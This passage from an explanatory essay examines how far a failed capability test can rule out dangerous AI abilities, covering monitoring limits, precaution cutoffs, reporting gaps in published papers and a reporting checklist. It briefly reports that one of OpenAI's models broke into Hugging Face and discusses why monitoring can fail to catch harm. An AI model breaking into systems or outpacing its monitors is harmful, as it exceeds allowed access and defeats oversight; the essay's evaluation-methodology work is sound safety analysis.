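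Goemans and colleagues warn that monitoring has limits, because harm may occur faster than a developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring also offers little protection once other people have the model's weights, because the developer can't take their copies offline.

The order in Anthropic's policy seems the most defensible. Developers can rely on an argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability while the danger is still unlikely, but they should switch to relying on safeguards before that argument becomes doubtful. They then have to decide how unlikely the capability must be for them to go without safeguards.

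### The costs of false alarms and misses

Let p be the probability that the capability is present after the failed test, C the cost of a precaution, and H the expected harm if the capability is present and the developer does nothing. If the precaution would prevent all of that harm, it is worth taking when

pH > C, or p > C/H

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as taking the precaution, the cutoff is a 1% probability of danger. With an even chance beforehand and a detection rate of 90%, a failed test leaves the probability at 9%, as calculated earlier, so the developer should still take the precaution. To get below 1%, the detection rate would have to be about 99%, and evaluators would need to succeed in all of around 299 independent controls to support that figure with 95% confidence.

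If the capability was already unlikely, with a probability of 5% before the test, perhaps because the model also fails much easier tasks, a failure at the same detection rate lowers the probability to 0.5%. A failed test can therefore rule out the danger when other evidence already suggests that the model lacks the capability, provided that the other failures don't come from the same gap in the library. A failed test alone is rarely enough for a model that might well have the capability.

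Precautions can delay work and require more computation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and the first results for Astra had come in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The company gave priority to moving safety research into the new environments, which suggests that the precautions had delayed some of that work too.

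Anthropic describes a less direct drawback of pausing. If one company pauses while others with weaker protections continue, it may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. This argument is stronger against a long pause by one company than against monitoring, which lets work continue. Because monitoring has fewer drawbacks than a pause, it is justified at a lower probability of danger, although it may prevent less of the harm.

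A miss may be impossible to correct, because some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a dilemma in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. A developer also bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a miss. The developer may therefore set a higher cutoff for taking precautions than the public would, which is a good reason to have outsiders review the decision.

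### What published papers leave out

Outsiders can review a failure only if they know what the evaluators tested. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, examines how often academic papers provide this information. It covers 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models in fields including medicine, law, programming, education and science.

Only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text stated when the tests took place. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. They give the hypothetical example of a paper that tests the small model GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis.

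The models in the papers were also behind the best available at the time. On Epoch AI's capability index, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers had to estimate most testing dates. In the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit didn't repeat any tests, so it can't show how many reported failures would disappear with a better model or setup.

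Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want authors to disclose details including the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools, prompting strategy and sampling settings. These details identify the setup, but readers need more information to judge a failure at a target outside an example library.

### What a report of a failure should state

| Item | What to report |
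|---|---|
| Library | What the examples cover, how the evaluators chose them, and which relevant kinds of target are missing |
| Distance to the target | The measure of distance, and how often the method succeeded at other targets about as far away |
| Positive controls | The number of successes and attempts on capabilities the model is known to have, and how closely these resemble the target |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, working hours and training examples, and whether performance was still improving at the limit |
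| Methods tried | Every prompting, steering and fine-tuning method, including those that failed, and whether they used the same examples |
| Scope of the claim | The model version, tasks and attackers to which the conclusion applies, and those to which it doesn't |

Suppose evaluators use a library of Python examples to test whether a model can find security flaws in COBOL programs, which many banks still use. The model fails, and they write: "The model cannot find flaws in COBOL software and therefore poses no cyber risk to banks." With invented figures, a better conclusion would be:

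In November 2026, version 2.1 of the model, with reasoning on and access to a command line, found none of the security flaws in 30 COBOL programs drawn at random from a collection of 400. The library of examples had 200 in Python and none in COBOL. The evaluators tried retrieved examples, plain instructions and fine-tuning on 50 COBOL demonstrations, with ten attempts per program for each method and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. Performance on the development tasks had stopped improving well below that limit. The library also had no Fortran or Pascal examples, but with the same procedure the model found 18 of 20 comparable flaws that it was known to be able to find in Fortran and Pascal programs. The COBOL result is evidence that people with similar methods and resources could not use this version to find most flaws of this kind. It does not cover flaws that span several programs,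 attackers with better demonstrations, or other ways to attack a bank.

Readers can use the figures to check how strong a claim "most" is. Thirty failures give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the share of programs in which this procedure would succeed. The 18 successes in 20 controls are compatible with a detection rate as low as about 72%, so the model might be able to find the flaw in up to about 13% of the programs. That would be around 53 of the 400 programs in the collection, and an attacker may need to find the flaw in only one of them.

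Without the Fortran and Pascal results, the evaluators could conclude only that their methods had found no flaws. If they had used only the Python examples and no fine-tuning, they would also have to report that the method had never worked at a similar distance from the library. Either way, a bank or regulator would have little reason to relax its precautions.
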